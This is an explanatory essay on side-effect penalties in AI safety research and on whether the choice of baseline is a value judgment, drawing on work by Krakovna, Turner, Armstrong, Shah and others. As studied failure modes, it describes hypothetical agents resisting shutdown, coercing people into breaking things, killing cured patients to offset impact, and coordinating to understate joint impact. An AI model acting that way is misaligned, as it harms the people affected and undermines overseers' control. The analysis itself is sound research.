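# The choice of baseline in measures of AI side effects, and whether it is a value judgment

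## Side-effect penalties and what a baseline does

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI system makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. The standard example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room. Its designer rewarded it only for delivering the box, so it knocks over a vase that stands on the shortest path. The robot has not malfunctioned, since going around the vase would have taken a few more steps and the reward gave it no reason to take them.

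The obvious fix is to subtract points for breaking the vase. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, granted that this works for a vase the designer has thought of, but a robot can also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such mishap in advance. Anything left off the list has no value in the reward, so the robot will sacrifice it for even the smallest gain in speed. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, judged explicit lists laborious, brittle and unlikely to carry over to other settings.

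The alternative is to penalize change in general. An impact measure, or side-effect penalty, lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed its environment. Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons this might work. First, people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an arbitrary disruption is more likely to hurt than to help. Second, knocking over furniture is bad during almost any task, so a single penalty might serve many tasks. Measuring change requires comparing the current state of the world with a reference state, called the baseline.

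### The parts of the penalty

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from numerical feedback. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including details such as where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do at a given step, and it leads to a next state, either with certainty or with some probability. The reward is the number the agent receives as it acts, and training pushes the agent toward behavior that collects as much reward as possible. Many of these models also contain a no-op, an action that stands for doing nothing. In a toy grid world, the no-op is easy to define as staying in the same square. In other settings, it can be unclear what counts as doing nothing. For example, Amodei and colleagues describe a robot holding a heavy box, which would hardly be passive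 if it suddenly stopped moving.

With these terms the general form of the penalty is short:

total reward = task reward − penalty weight × d(actual state; baseline state)

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that this form covers most proposals in the literature. A designer who uses it has three things to choose.

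The baseline is the state, or course of events, with which the designer compares the actual world. It determines which changes the agent is penalized for. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that if the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing, then "any difference from that world is considered to be caused by the agent."

The deviation measure, written d, turns the difference between the two states into a number. It determines whether a broken vase adds a larger penalty than a moved chair, and whether a moved chair adds any penalty at all. The result depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant feature of the room under one description and a constantly changing one under another.

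The penalty weight sets how much each unit of impact subtracts from the agent's task reward. If the weight is too low, the agent still breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the agent does best by never moving. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) illustrates this trade-off with an experiment in which language-model agents received requests for favors, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm on those risky requests from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favors the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the added safety came from helping less. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weight while the system runs, instead of fixing it in advance, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

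Computing a side-effect penalty also requires a model of how the world behaves. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list such a prediction model as a basic requirement, alongside a default world and a measure of impact. An agent can remember the state it started in, but it has to simulate what would have happened if it had not been there.

Three baselines recur throughout the literature:

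- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

In the vase example, the designer's choice of baseline doesn't affect the first penalty. Nothing else in the room moves, so the vase would have stayed whole under all three baselines, and all three penalize the robot at the moment it breaks the vase. This agreement may be why the example is so persuasive, but it also makes the example a poor guide to choosing a baseline. The baselines give different results once other people or natural processes change the room too, or once the robot's earlier actions have consequences that are still unfolding.

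### Early history

In 1969, while trying to describe actions in formal logic, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a version of the difficulty of listing what should stay the same. It became known as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of someone who paints an object blue and then moves it into the garden. Most people would conclude that the object is still blue, but this doesn't follow in the logic unless the programmer adds a statement that moving a thing leaves its color alone, and a further statement for every other non-effect of every action. Amodei and colleagues noted the resemblance to side effects in a footnote. One difference is that the logician wants to infer that the color will stay the same, while the designer of a robot wants it to stay the same.

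Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made this a safety problem. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a given condition false at any point, even when a direct order requires it. A "restore" constraint lets the agent make the condition false if it makes it true again by the time it finishes, and a direct order takes priority if the two conflict.

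The baseline in both constraints is the world at the moment the user gives the command. The agent has no duty to protect a private file that everyone can already read at that moment, or to clean up after others. Weld and Etzioni also assumed, as was standard in planning research at the time, that only the agent changes the world. Under that assumption, the world would have stayed as the agent found it if the agent had never acted, so nobody had to choose between those two baselines. The user still had to write the constraints one by one.

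Comparison with an absent agent came from a separate worry about very powerful systems. In a 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Stuart Armstrong imagined a system that makes up to a thousand paperclips and is penalized for the difference between two predicted futures, one in which its program runs and one in which a chance event erases the program first. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed this into a general scheme, U = u − μR, where u is the task, R the penalty and μ the penalty's weight. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the system on. To give that world a definite probability, they supposed that the start signal runs through a wire in an unstable gas, and that the gas has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

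Armstrong and Levinstein also saw a problem with comparing two worlds in full detail, which is that everything an agent does or fails to do alters the position of particles everywhere, and the differences compound. The penalty should register only *important* impact. Their main suggestion was to compare the two worlds on millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no system could seize much power without disturbing some of these variables.

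Amodei and colleagues considered two comparisons. The first measures how far the current state is from the initial state. They called this naive because an agent that minimizes that distance will resist every source of change, including nature and other agents. The second compares the agent's effects with those of a passive policy. This filters out changes that would have happened anyway, but someone has to define "passive".

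Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, pointed out that a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. Most later work depends on this distinction. Earlier methods had paired a particular baseline with a particular measure. Researchers in safe exploration, who wanted agents to be able to return to where they began, used the starting state as the baseline and measured how hard it is to get back. Armstrong and Levinstein used inaction as the baseline and measured the distance between states. Krakovna and colleagues argued that both combinations were poor. Treating the two choices separately let experimenters vary one while holding the other fixed and see which of them produced a given kind of misbehavior.

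Researchers still compare outcomes with what would happen without the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the threshold between benefit and detriment at the value people would obtain if nobody deployed the agent. They compare values rather than states, which presupposes preferences over what happens. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers working on language models that operate software tools have considered unwanted changes mostly when evaluating models and less when training them.

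### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues based their deviation measure on the idea that a harmful change makes some states unreachable. Once the vase is broken, no sequence of actions leads to a state where it is whole.

Reachability, R(x; y), measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent needs N steps, R is γ^N, where γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If it cannot get there, R is 0. Where outcomes are uncertain, R is the expected value of γ^N under the best available plan. With γ = 1, R shows only whether the agent can reach y. With γ = 0.99, R also depends on how long it takes. If the robot could mend a broken vase in ten steps, the state with the whole vase has a reachability of about 0.90, so even a repairable breakage incurs some penalty.

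Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with the baseline. In the form that Naiff and Goel give it:

d(s; b) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all n possible states x.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the measure with two vases that the agent can break but not mend. There are four possible states: both vases whole, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. With γ = 1 and a baseline in which both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four states from the baseline. Breaking the left vase makes two of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the right vase as well makes three unreachable, and the penalty rises to 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives a penalty of 1 after the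 first vase is broken and still 1 after the second, so breaking the second vase adds no penalty.

A small calculation also shows how the weight affects the agent's choices. Suppose there is one vase, the only states counted are "whole" and "broken", and the penalty applies once, at the end. Breaking the vase loses one state of two, so d is 0.5. If the detour reduces the robot's task reward by 2 points, the robot goes around whenever the weight is above 4. Now suppose an agent gets 50 points for making an omelette, which requires breaking an egg. The loss is again 0.5, and the agent cooks as long as the weight is below 100. With any weight between 4 and 100, the agent therefore avoids breaking the vase but makes the omelette, as Krakovna and colleagues wanted. The penalty is the same for the egg and the vase, so the difference in behavior comes only from the task reward.

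Because of the "max" in the formula, the penalty ignores gains. If the agent makes a state easier to reach than it would have been in the baseline, the difference is negative and counts as zero. A designer can instead use the absolute difference, |R(b; x) − R(s; x)|, which counts changes in either direction. The two versions disagree on an example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which a robot's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. Suppose the baseline is the world in which the robot did nothing, at a time when the vase has already fallen. "Whole" can't be reached from there, but both "whole" and "broken" can be reached from the actual world, where the vase is safe. With γ = 1, the version that counts only losses gives a penalty of 0, because the robot has made neither state harder to reach. The version that counts all changes gives 0.5,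 the same penalty the robot would have received for smashing a vase that was in no danger.

That seems a strong reason not to count gains, but an agent can also become dangerous by acquiring abilities, and a measure of losses alone misses this. Attainable utility preservation, a related measure of how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, counts both gains and losses, and Naiff and Goel list a weaker incentive to amass power among its advantages. The penalty for an action therefore depends on both the baseline and the deviation measure, and changing one may answer an objection to the other.

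### When a choice is a value judgment

A choice is technical if the facts and the stated task settle it. It is a value judgment if people who agree on both can still disagree about the choice, because they differ on which changes matter or who is responsible for them. If two engineers disagree about which simulator better predicts where a vase will land, they can test both. But the owners of a house may agree on what a robot will do and what its task is, and still disagree about whether a scratched floor is as bad as a chipped cup, or whether a cup dropped by a startled guest should count against the robot.

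The word "stated" is needed. If the owners add a requirement to the errand that the floor must stay unmarked, that settles the quarrel about scratches for the robot's purposes. But they have settled it by writing a preference into the task, not by discovering a fact.

Calling the choice of baseline a value judgment can mean any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The weakest claim is that changing the baseline changes the penalty for the same conduct in the same world. Calculation and experiment can test this. Confirming it would not be enough to show that the choice is a value judgment, since two thermometers can also disagree because one is broken.

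A much stronger claim is that value-free grounds do not settle the choice of baseline. On this view, the facts, the stated task and the amount of computation required still leave more than one candidate. One good technical reason that singled out a baseline for every task would refute the claim. It is closely related to a wider dispute over whether a useful impact measure can be value-agnostic, meaning that a designer can compute it without information about what people want.

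The remaining claim is that designers usually leave the choice of baseline unstated or present it as an implementation detail. This is a claim about practice, and it doesn't depend on whether the choice has a correct technical answer. Designers could leave the choice unstated even if a correct answer existed and they had all happened to adopt it, and if there were no such answer, researchers could still say openly which changes they had decided to hold an agent responsible for.

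## Comparing with the world as the system found it

The starting-state baseline is a record of the world, s₀, that the agent stores when it begins. The penalty after each action depends on d(s; s₀), the distance of the present state s from that record. The record does not change while the agent runs, so if the agent breaks a vase in its first minute, the breakage still counts toward the penalty an hour later unless the vase has been mended.

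Safe exploration methods use this baseline to stop an agent from doing permanent damage while it learns by trial and error. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that decline any action that would make it too hard to return to the starting state. In some versions, the agent also learns a second set of behaviors for resetting the room, and is rewarded for reaching states like the ones it started from. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return is harsher than a penalty, because it would forbid breaking an egg for an omelette, however much the omelette was worth.

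Some work on software agents uses the same idea. *Planarian* (2026) argues that an agent working on a computer needs a way to roll the machine back after a mistake, such as deleting a required file or writing the wrong entry to a database. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, compares the data before and after each run and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or updated. A run with any change outside the task's requirements scores zero.

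That rule is fair because each run takes place in an isolated copy of the software, where the agent causes every difference. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that the starting state works well as a baseline when the agent is the only source of change. On a live database, where colleagues enter orders while the agent works, the same comparison would count their orders as the agent's side effects, and a full rollback would erase them.

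### Interference

Most places change without the agent. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the example of a clock, whose moving hands take the room further from the snapshot every minute. Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent will resist such changes. This is called interference, where an agent prevents changes that other people or nature would have made, in order to lower its own penalty.

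On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a person about to eat a sandwich. Once the person has eaten it, nobody can do anything else with it, so a measure based on reachable states registers a loss. The agent can prevent the loss by taking the sandwich away.

The designer can't fix this by adjusting the penalty weight. Suppose there are only two states, "uneaten" and "eaten", and the penalty uses relative reachability with γ = 1. If the person eats, one of the two states becomes unreachable and d is 0.5, the same as if the agent had smashed a vase. If the agent takes the sandwich and keeps it, both states remain reachable and d is 0. If taking it reduces the agent's task reward by 1 point because of lost time, the agent takes the sandwich at any weight above 2. In the earlier vase calculation, the robot needed a weight above 4 before it would give up 2 points to walk around the vase.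 So any weight high enough to protect the vase also makes the agent take the sandwich. Krakovna and colleagues saw this behavior in a simulated sushi restaurant, where agents took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

A more sophisticated deviation measure would not help much either, because it would still compare only the snapshot and the present state. A vase that the cat knocked over looks the same as one that the robot knocked over, so no such measure can tell the two cases apart unless the description of the state includes a history of who did what.

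### Clingy agents and scapegoating agents

Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, discussed the problem in the post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. He called an agent clingy if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. In his view, this happens partly because designers model people as objects, like vases, and ignore that people make choices.

Turner proposed a rule meant to penalize the agent for its own effects but not for other people's decisions. This creates the opposite problem. If the agent isn't penalized when a person breaks a vase, it can get a person to break it, for instance by threatening them. This is called scapegoating. An agent with a starting-state baseline has no reason to scapegoat, because it is penalized for the broken vase whoever breaks it, but that same penalty gives it an incentive to be clingy.

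Turner presented this as a trade-off between two assumptions. Holding the agent responsible for everything that happens gives it a motive to restrict people's freedom, while exempting whatever people do assumes that the agent can't corrupt them. A rule between these extremes would need to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons after the agent has done something. Turner could not find a neutral way to make that distinction. He came to doubt that any concise solution would avoid "difficult value judgments on what kinds of influence are acceptable", though he added that he had worked on the problem only briefly. His doubt seems well founded, because two people can agree on the robot's task and on every word it said to a guest, and still disagree about whether it persuaded or manipulated the guest.

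One commenter questioned whether penalizing an agent for people's reactions would lead it to immobilize them, because immobilizing people is also a very large effect. The penalty might instead teach the agent to leave them alone. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset. Small cases support his worry for the starting-state baseline. With γ = 1, locking the kitchen door adds nothing to the agent's penalty, because the agent can unlock the door again, while every sandwich eaten in the kitchen increases the penalty.

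### Comparing with the current state

In a variant of this baseline, the agent compares each new state with the state just before its latest action, so the penalty covers only what changed during that step. The agent still has a reason to interfere, since a sandwich that someone eats during the step counts as a change. It also loses its reason to repair anything, because once the vase is broken, the next baseline includes the broken vase and the agent gains nothing by mending it.

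Turner liked this variant but objected that it would reward an agent for avoiding shutdown. Suppose the deviation measure tracks how well the agent could pursue a range of goals. If the agent lets someone switch it off, it can no longer pursue any goal, and the measure shows a very large change. If it resists, its abilities stay about the same and the penalty is small.

The fixed snapshot seems open to the same objection, because the agent was running when it took the snapshot. Yet in a test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalized for changing the starting state did not disable their off switch. The researchers thought this was probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on which change the measure scores as larger, the loss of the switch or the loss of the agent's abilities.

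### The starting state as evidence of what people want

*Conservative Agency* identifies the assumption that would justify using the starting state as the baseline despite these faults. It is a version of Amodei and colleagues' point that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. But Lindner and colleagues pointed out that some impact is neutral or even good.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns the assumption into a method for inferring what people want. People have been acting in a house long before a robot arrives, so the state the robot finds it in carries information about their preferences. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

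Suppose a resident who didn't care about the vase would have a 1 in 2 chance of breaking it each time she walked across the room. After five walks, the chance that it is still whole is 1 in 32. If she does care, it is almost certainly whole, so an intact vase is about 32 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. An unworn patch of floor that she had no reason to cross would not be evidence of what she cares about, because it would look the same whatever that was.

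Shah and colleagues called their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It works as follows:

1. The designer lists features of the world, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that the resident, Alice, assigns a weight to each. Together the weights, θ, make up her reward.
2. The algorithm assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps. She usually picks the best action when much is at stake and acts almost at random when little is.
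3. For a given θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state s₀. The total is p(s₀ | θ).
4. It searches for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, after allowing for a prior guess about the weights.
5. The robot then maximizes θ_Alice + λθ_task, where θ_task is the reward its designer wrote and λ sets how much the task counts.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the designer's reward left something out. They compared it with three alternatives: following the task reward alone, adding a penalty for distance from the starting state, and adding a relative reachability penalty with an inaction baseline. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted.

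| Test | Task reward alone | Distance from starting state | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Collecting apples | no | no | no | yes |
| Train batteries, with the train in the task reward | yes | only at a low weight | only at a low weight | yes |
| Train batteries, with the train left out | no | no | no | yes |
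| Vase that Alice never passed | no | yes | yes | no |

In a pure case of interference, the robot with the distance penalty broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since no preference about position helped explain what the robot saw.

In the battery test, Alice had started with two batteries, and the robot found one battery and a running train. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run, so the robot fetched the other battery, which both penalties treated as a side effect. But RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. Wanting the train to run and wanting to get rid of batteries lead to nearly the same state, so a single snapshot is hardly enough to distinguish them.

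Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show the method's properties, and gave the robot a perfect model of how each world works. They also wrote the list of features by hand, and a designer who includes "broken vases" has already decided that someone might care about vases.

Later papers extended the idea. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as one of many kinds of human feedback. In its example, a robot sees a pristine carpet beside a paved path and can infer that people have been keeping off the carpet. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), by Lindner, Shah and colleagues, replaced the sum over all pasts, which is feasible only in tiny worlds, with a learned model that runs backward in time from the observed state. Given a single state of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the algorithm could infer how the cheetah must have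 moved and reproduce the skill. The states in these experiments came from simulated agents already trained for the behavior, so the assumption that someone had optimized the state was true by construction.

### Whose arrangement, and from which day

RLSP assumes a single Alice, but most rooms are the work of several people who want different things. A shared kitchen reflects the habits of whoever tidied it last, and the temperature of an office reflects the wishes of whoever controls the thermostat. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange household objects in pantries, fridges and other settings, so that a robot could learn where each person would put new items. In the fridge arrangements, real people differed from one another more unevenly than the rule-following users that earlier researchers had invented,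 and each person was less consistent from one occasion to the next. Models that used both a person's past arrangements and the current one did better than models that used only one of these sources. A single snapshot of a room is therefore weak evidence of what one person wants, and even weaker evidence of what a household wants.

Some features of a home suit nobody, or harm someone who lives there. Suppose a wheelchair user lives in a house with a step at the front door. A starting-state penalty counts adding a ramp as impact, just as it counts breaking a vase. The inference can handle this case if the agent separates what the user deliberately designed from what she could not control, as Lindner, Shah and their co-authors stressed it must. She couldn't remove the step, so its presence is no evidence that she wants it, and a correct inference gives it a weight near zero. The robot then has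 no reason to avoid adding a ramp, although it has no reason to add one either.

This reply depends on knowing what people could have done. The same paper gives the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. He could physically have cleaned it, so a model that leaves out his workload will imply that he likes the mess. Better information about Bob's week would help, so the difficulty is partly factual.

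Discounting whatever nobody worked for also discounts good things that people depend on but nobody brought about. Shah and colleagues' example is oxygen. People want the atmosphere to contain it, but they didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer the preference. They thought this mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems. The last row of the table shows a small version of the problem. The robot walked through the distant vase because Alice had never had to avoid it. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, its inference included pasts in which she might have broken the vase, and it left the vase alone. The plain snapshot protects both the oxygen and the step, while the inference protects neither. Which error is worse depends on how much good and how much harm people think the unplanned parts of the world contain.

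The date of delivery is also hard to justify as a standard. Suppose a storm on Monday night leaves mud all over a carpet. A robot that arrived on Monday morning lowers its penalty by cleaning the carpet, because its baseline is the carpet without the mud. An identical robot that arrives on Tuesday is penalized for the same cleaning because its baseline includes the mud, even though the owners want the same thing in both cases. Accounts of harm that compare a person's condition before and after an event have a similar problem, because it is hard to specify when "before" is.

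The inference handles the mud better, because a robot that knows about the storm can reason that nobody has had time to clean. But the moment of deployment still matters, because RLSP treats it as the end of Alice's plan. If the robot starts work when she has just made a sandwich, an uneaten sandwich looks like her goal. Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference because it still uses the starting state as its reference. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that a robot that sees only part of a long plan may infer the wrong preferences. The result also depends on T, the assumed length of the past. When T was too short, the robot learned little about what Alice wanted. When it was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but inferred that Alice cared little about apples, since she had collected only two in 100 steps.

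Even a correct inference leaves the robot reluctant to change anything. Shah's 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias" and concludes that the robot will usually need other information about what people want. In RLSP, the factor λ sets the weight of an instruction to change the house relative to the inferred wish to keep it as it is. The experimenters could tune λ because they had written Alice's true reward themselves. Outside such a test, nobody has that reward, and Shah and colleagues suggested that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

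## Comparing with a world in which the system never acted

With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty for cleaning the carpet no longer depends on whether the robot arrives before or after Monday's storm. In either case, the carpet would be muddy on Tuesday if the robot had done nothing since it started.

The agent has to predict this baseline, and the prediction changes as time passes. In Naiff and Goel's description, the world starts in the first state, s₀, and runs for t steps while the agent takes the no-op at each one. If chance affects what happens, the result is a set of possible states, each with a probability.

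### Never switched on, or present and passive

"Doing nothing" can mean that the system never started, or that it is present but takes the no-op at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the actual world with the first kind of baseline. Most later work, including the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, uses the second. Lindner and colleagues noted that the two differ because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there.

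To keep such effects out of the penalty, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested sealing the system in a box, so that nobody outside could see whether it was running and only its decisions would make a difference. They also noticed that if the start signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so their baseline world, which was meant to lack the system, would soon contain it. The system would have to leave these later attempts out of its prediction.

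Sometimes the two forms give opposite results. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent then takes the no-op at every step, the car is likely to crash, so the baseline already includes a crash and causing one adds little or nothing to the penalty. If nobody had switched the agent on, the human would still be driving, and the same crash would count in full. The car's physics is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide whether to count the takeover as the agent's action or as part of its starting situation.

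### Changes that would have happened anyway

Either form removes the agent's motive to interfere. In the sandwich example, again scored with relative reachability, the agent does nothing in the baseline and the person eats, so "uneaten" is out of reach. If the person also eats in the actual world, the worlds match and d is 0. If the agent takes the sandwich away, "uneaten" stays reachable, but relative reachability ignores gains, so d is still 0. Taking the sandwich therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and the agent loses 1 point for the time it takes, so it leaves the sandwich alone whatever the penalty's weight. The measure still penalizes the agent for breaking the vase.

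This comparison can understate a system's impact when another system would have done the same thing. The page *low impact* on Arbital, an AI alignment wiki, describes two systems with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each can predict that the work would have gone ahead without it, so each counts its own impact as almost zero, however much the two change together.

### Offsetting

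The initial inaction baseline also creates a new incentive for offsetting, in which an agent undoes effects of its earlier actions to return to the baseline. In an example from *low impact*, a system has to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. It cures the patients and then keeps the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure. It would match the baseline even more closely if the cured patients died on the dates the disease would have killed them.

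People can also want a system to offset its effects. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed a system that causes pollution while building a nuclear power plant. The baseline has no plant and no pollution, so cleaning up the pollution brings the world closer to the baseline, and people would want the system to do it.

The penalty formula treats these cases the same way. Suppose d is 1 in every year that some feature of the world differs from the baseline, the penalty weight is 2, and the effort of undoing the difference takes 1 point off the agent's score. If a patient who would have died is alive, the agent loses 2 points every year until it ends the patient's life, which takes off only 1 point. The same numbers apply if a river that would have been clean is polluted, so the agent has as much reason to end the patient's life as to clean the river.

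Using relative reachability as the deviation measure helps with the patient. With γ = 1, a living patient counts as a gain, so the agent has no penalty to remove. With γ = 0.99, a small penalty returns because death is now a few steps away instead of already present. Krakovna gave this explanation for simulated agents that rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. The problem can also arise when the task is to remove something. If an agent takes down an unsafe shed, the state with the shed standing becomes harder to reach, so the agent can lower its penalty by rebuilding the shed after it collects its reward.

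In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) proposed that undoing an effect is desirable unless the effect is part of the task's objective. People wanted the cure so that patients would live longer, and nobody wanted the power plant for its pollution, so this criterion gives the right answer in both cases. But applying it requires knowing why people set the task, and the instruction "cure cancer" doesn't include the reason. Krakovna said on AXRP that separating the wanted consequences of a cure from its side effects might require information about human preferences.

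Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would allow too much, though it would be simpler. *Low impact* gives the example of a system that has to paint all cars pink. People should be free to notice the new color, but the same exemption would cover paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the job is done. The page discusses a rule that doesn't depend on values, which is to exempt only the effects that most ways of doing the task would have. People would notice the color under most ways of painting a car, while only a few would lead to runaway copying. The page also gives a counterexample to this rule, in which a system shuts down a nuclear plant. The system should prevent a release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some.

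Krakovna preferred to keep the initial inaction baseline and change the task reward. She had returned to that baseline after finding that the stepwise version discourages even useful offsetting. In the example above, the agent could earn 3 points for every year the patient is alive, instead of a single reward for the cure. Killing the patient would then avoid 2 points of penalty but lose 3 points of reward.

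Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harmful side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist shutdown.

Krakovna also suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, though she said this felt "a bit hacky". The cured patients would then be alive in the new baseline. But if the reward for the power plant arrives when the plant starts running, any pollution already in the river also becomes part of the new baseline, and the agent no longer has a reason to clean it up.

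Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a more elaborate way to allow one large, wanted effect. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and a laser could deflect it. One system works out the horizontal aim and another the vertical aim, and each calculates its impact on the assumption that the other is switched off. The laser would then miss, so each system can report the correct aim and still count its impact as low. Together they hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if the systems can observe each other, because each can then tell that its assumption is false.

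Offsetting becomes more dangerous as time passes. Naiff and Goel warned that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on it. A robot that built a footbridge ten years ago could return to the baseline by removing it, even though families have since moved to the far bank. Krakovna similarly argued that when an agent runs continuously, the world in which it never acted drifts further from the real one, until it is no longer clear why the two should be compared.

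### Preserving future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argued that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. Breaking a vase, for example, matters because someone may want to put flowers in it.

They turned this into a bonus for keeping later tasks possible. In outline, the calculation has four steps:

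1. After the agent has worked for some time, a model predicts where the world would be had the agent taken the no-op throughout. An imaginary reference agent starts from there.
2. The program picks a future task at random. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely.
3. It works out how many steps the real agent would need, n, and how many the reference agent would need, n′.
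4. The agent earns γ to the power of whichever number is larger. If either agent can't do the task, it earns nothing.

With γ = 0.99, the task of putting flowers in the vase contributes 0.95 if both agents could do it in five steps, and 0 if the real agent has broken the vase. A task that needs the uneaten sandwich contributes 0 whatever the real agent does, because the reference agent let the person eat it. The real agent also gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been, because it has to wait for the reference agent to finish.

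Without the reference agent, the bonus causes interference. In a two-state example from the paper, the world moves irreversibly from a first state to a second unless the agent prevents the change. With γ = 0.99, the agent prevents it unless future tasks that need the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the first. In the simulated sushi restaurant, agents without a reference agent interfered with the dish once per episode, and agents with one never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the rates were 0.64 without a reference agent and 0.05 with one.

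The paper also formally defines interference, using the case where the task reward is zero and the agent receives only the bonus. There is an incentive to interfere if any policy then earns more than the default policy, which might be to always do nothing (the no-op).

The proof is short for a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. The larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no policy can earn more than γ^n′ on any future task. An agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so n equals n′ and the agent earns that maximum.

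This argument fails when events are random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine that a person has a 10% chance of walking into the room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Suppose a future task needs the vase, and the program draws chance events separately for the agent's world and the reference agent's world. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent blocks the person, the vase always survives in the agent's world, so the probability rises to 0.9 and the agent gets more reward than it would for doing nothing.

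The paper's remedy is to make chance events turn out the same way in both worlds. If the person was going to come in, they do so in both, and the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent blocks them. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, the number from which it generates chance events. Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do this outside a simulator, where nobody can rerun events to learn whether the person would have come in.

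Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that in deterministic worlds the definition identifies the best policy when there is no task but doesn't rank the others. Once the agent has a task, it must choose among those others. Krakovna agreed that this needed more work.

### Chaos and the choice of features

Armstrong and Levinstein had raised the problem that tiny differences compound, which is worst in chaotic systems such as the weather. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who lifts a finger, which changes the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. Lindner and colleagues concluded that if the penalty counts all such differences, the agent will do nothing, and that if the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts, it will cause harm that is indistinguishable under the penalty from the chaos.

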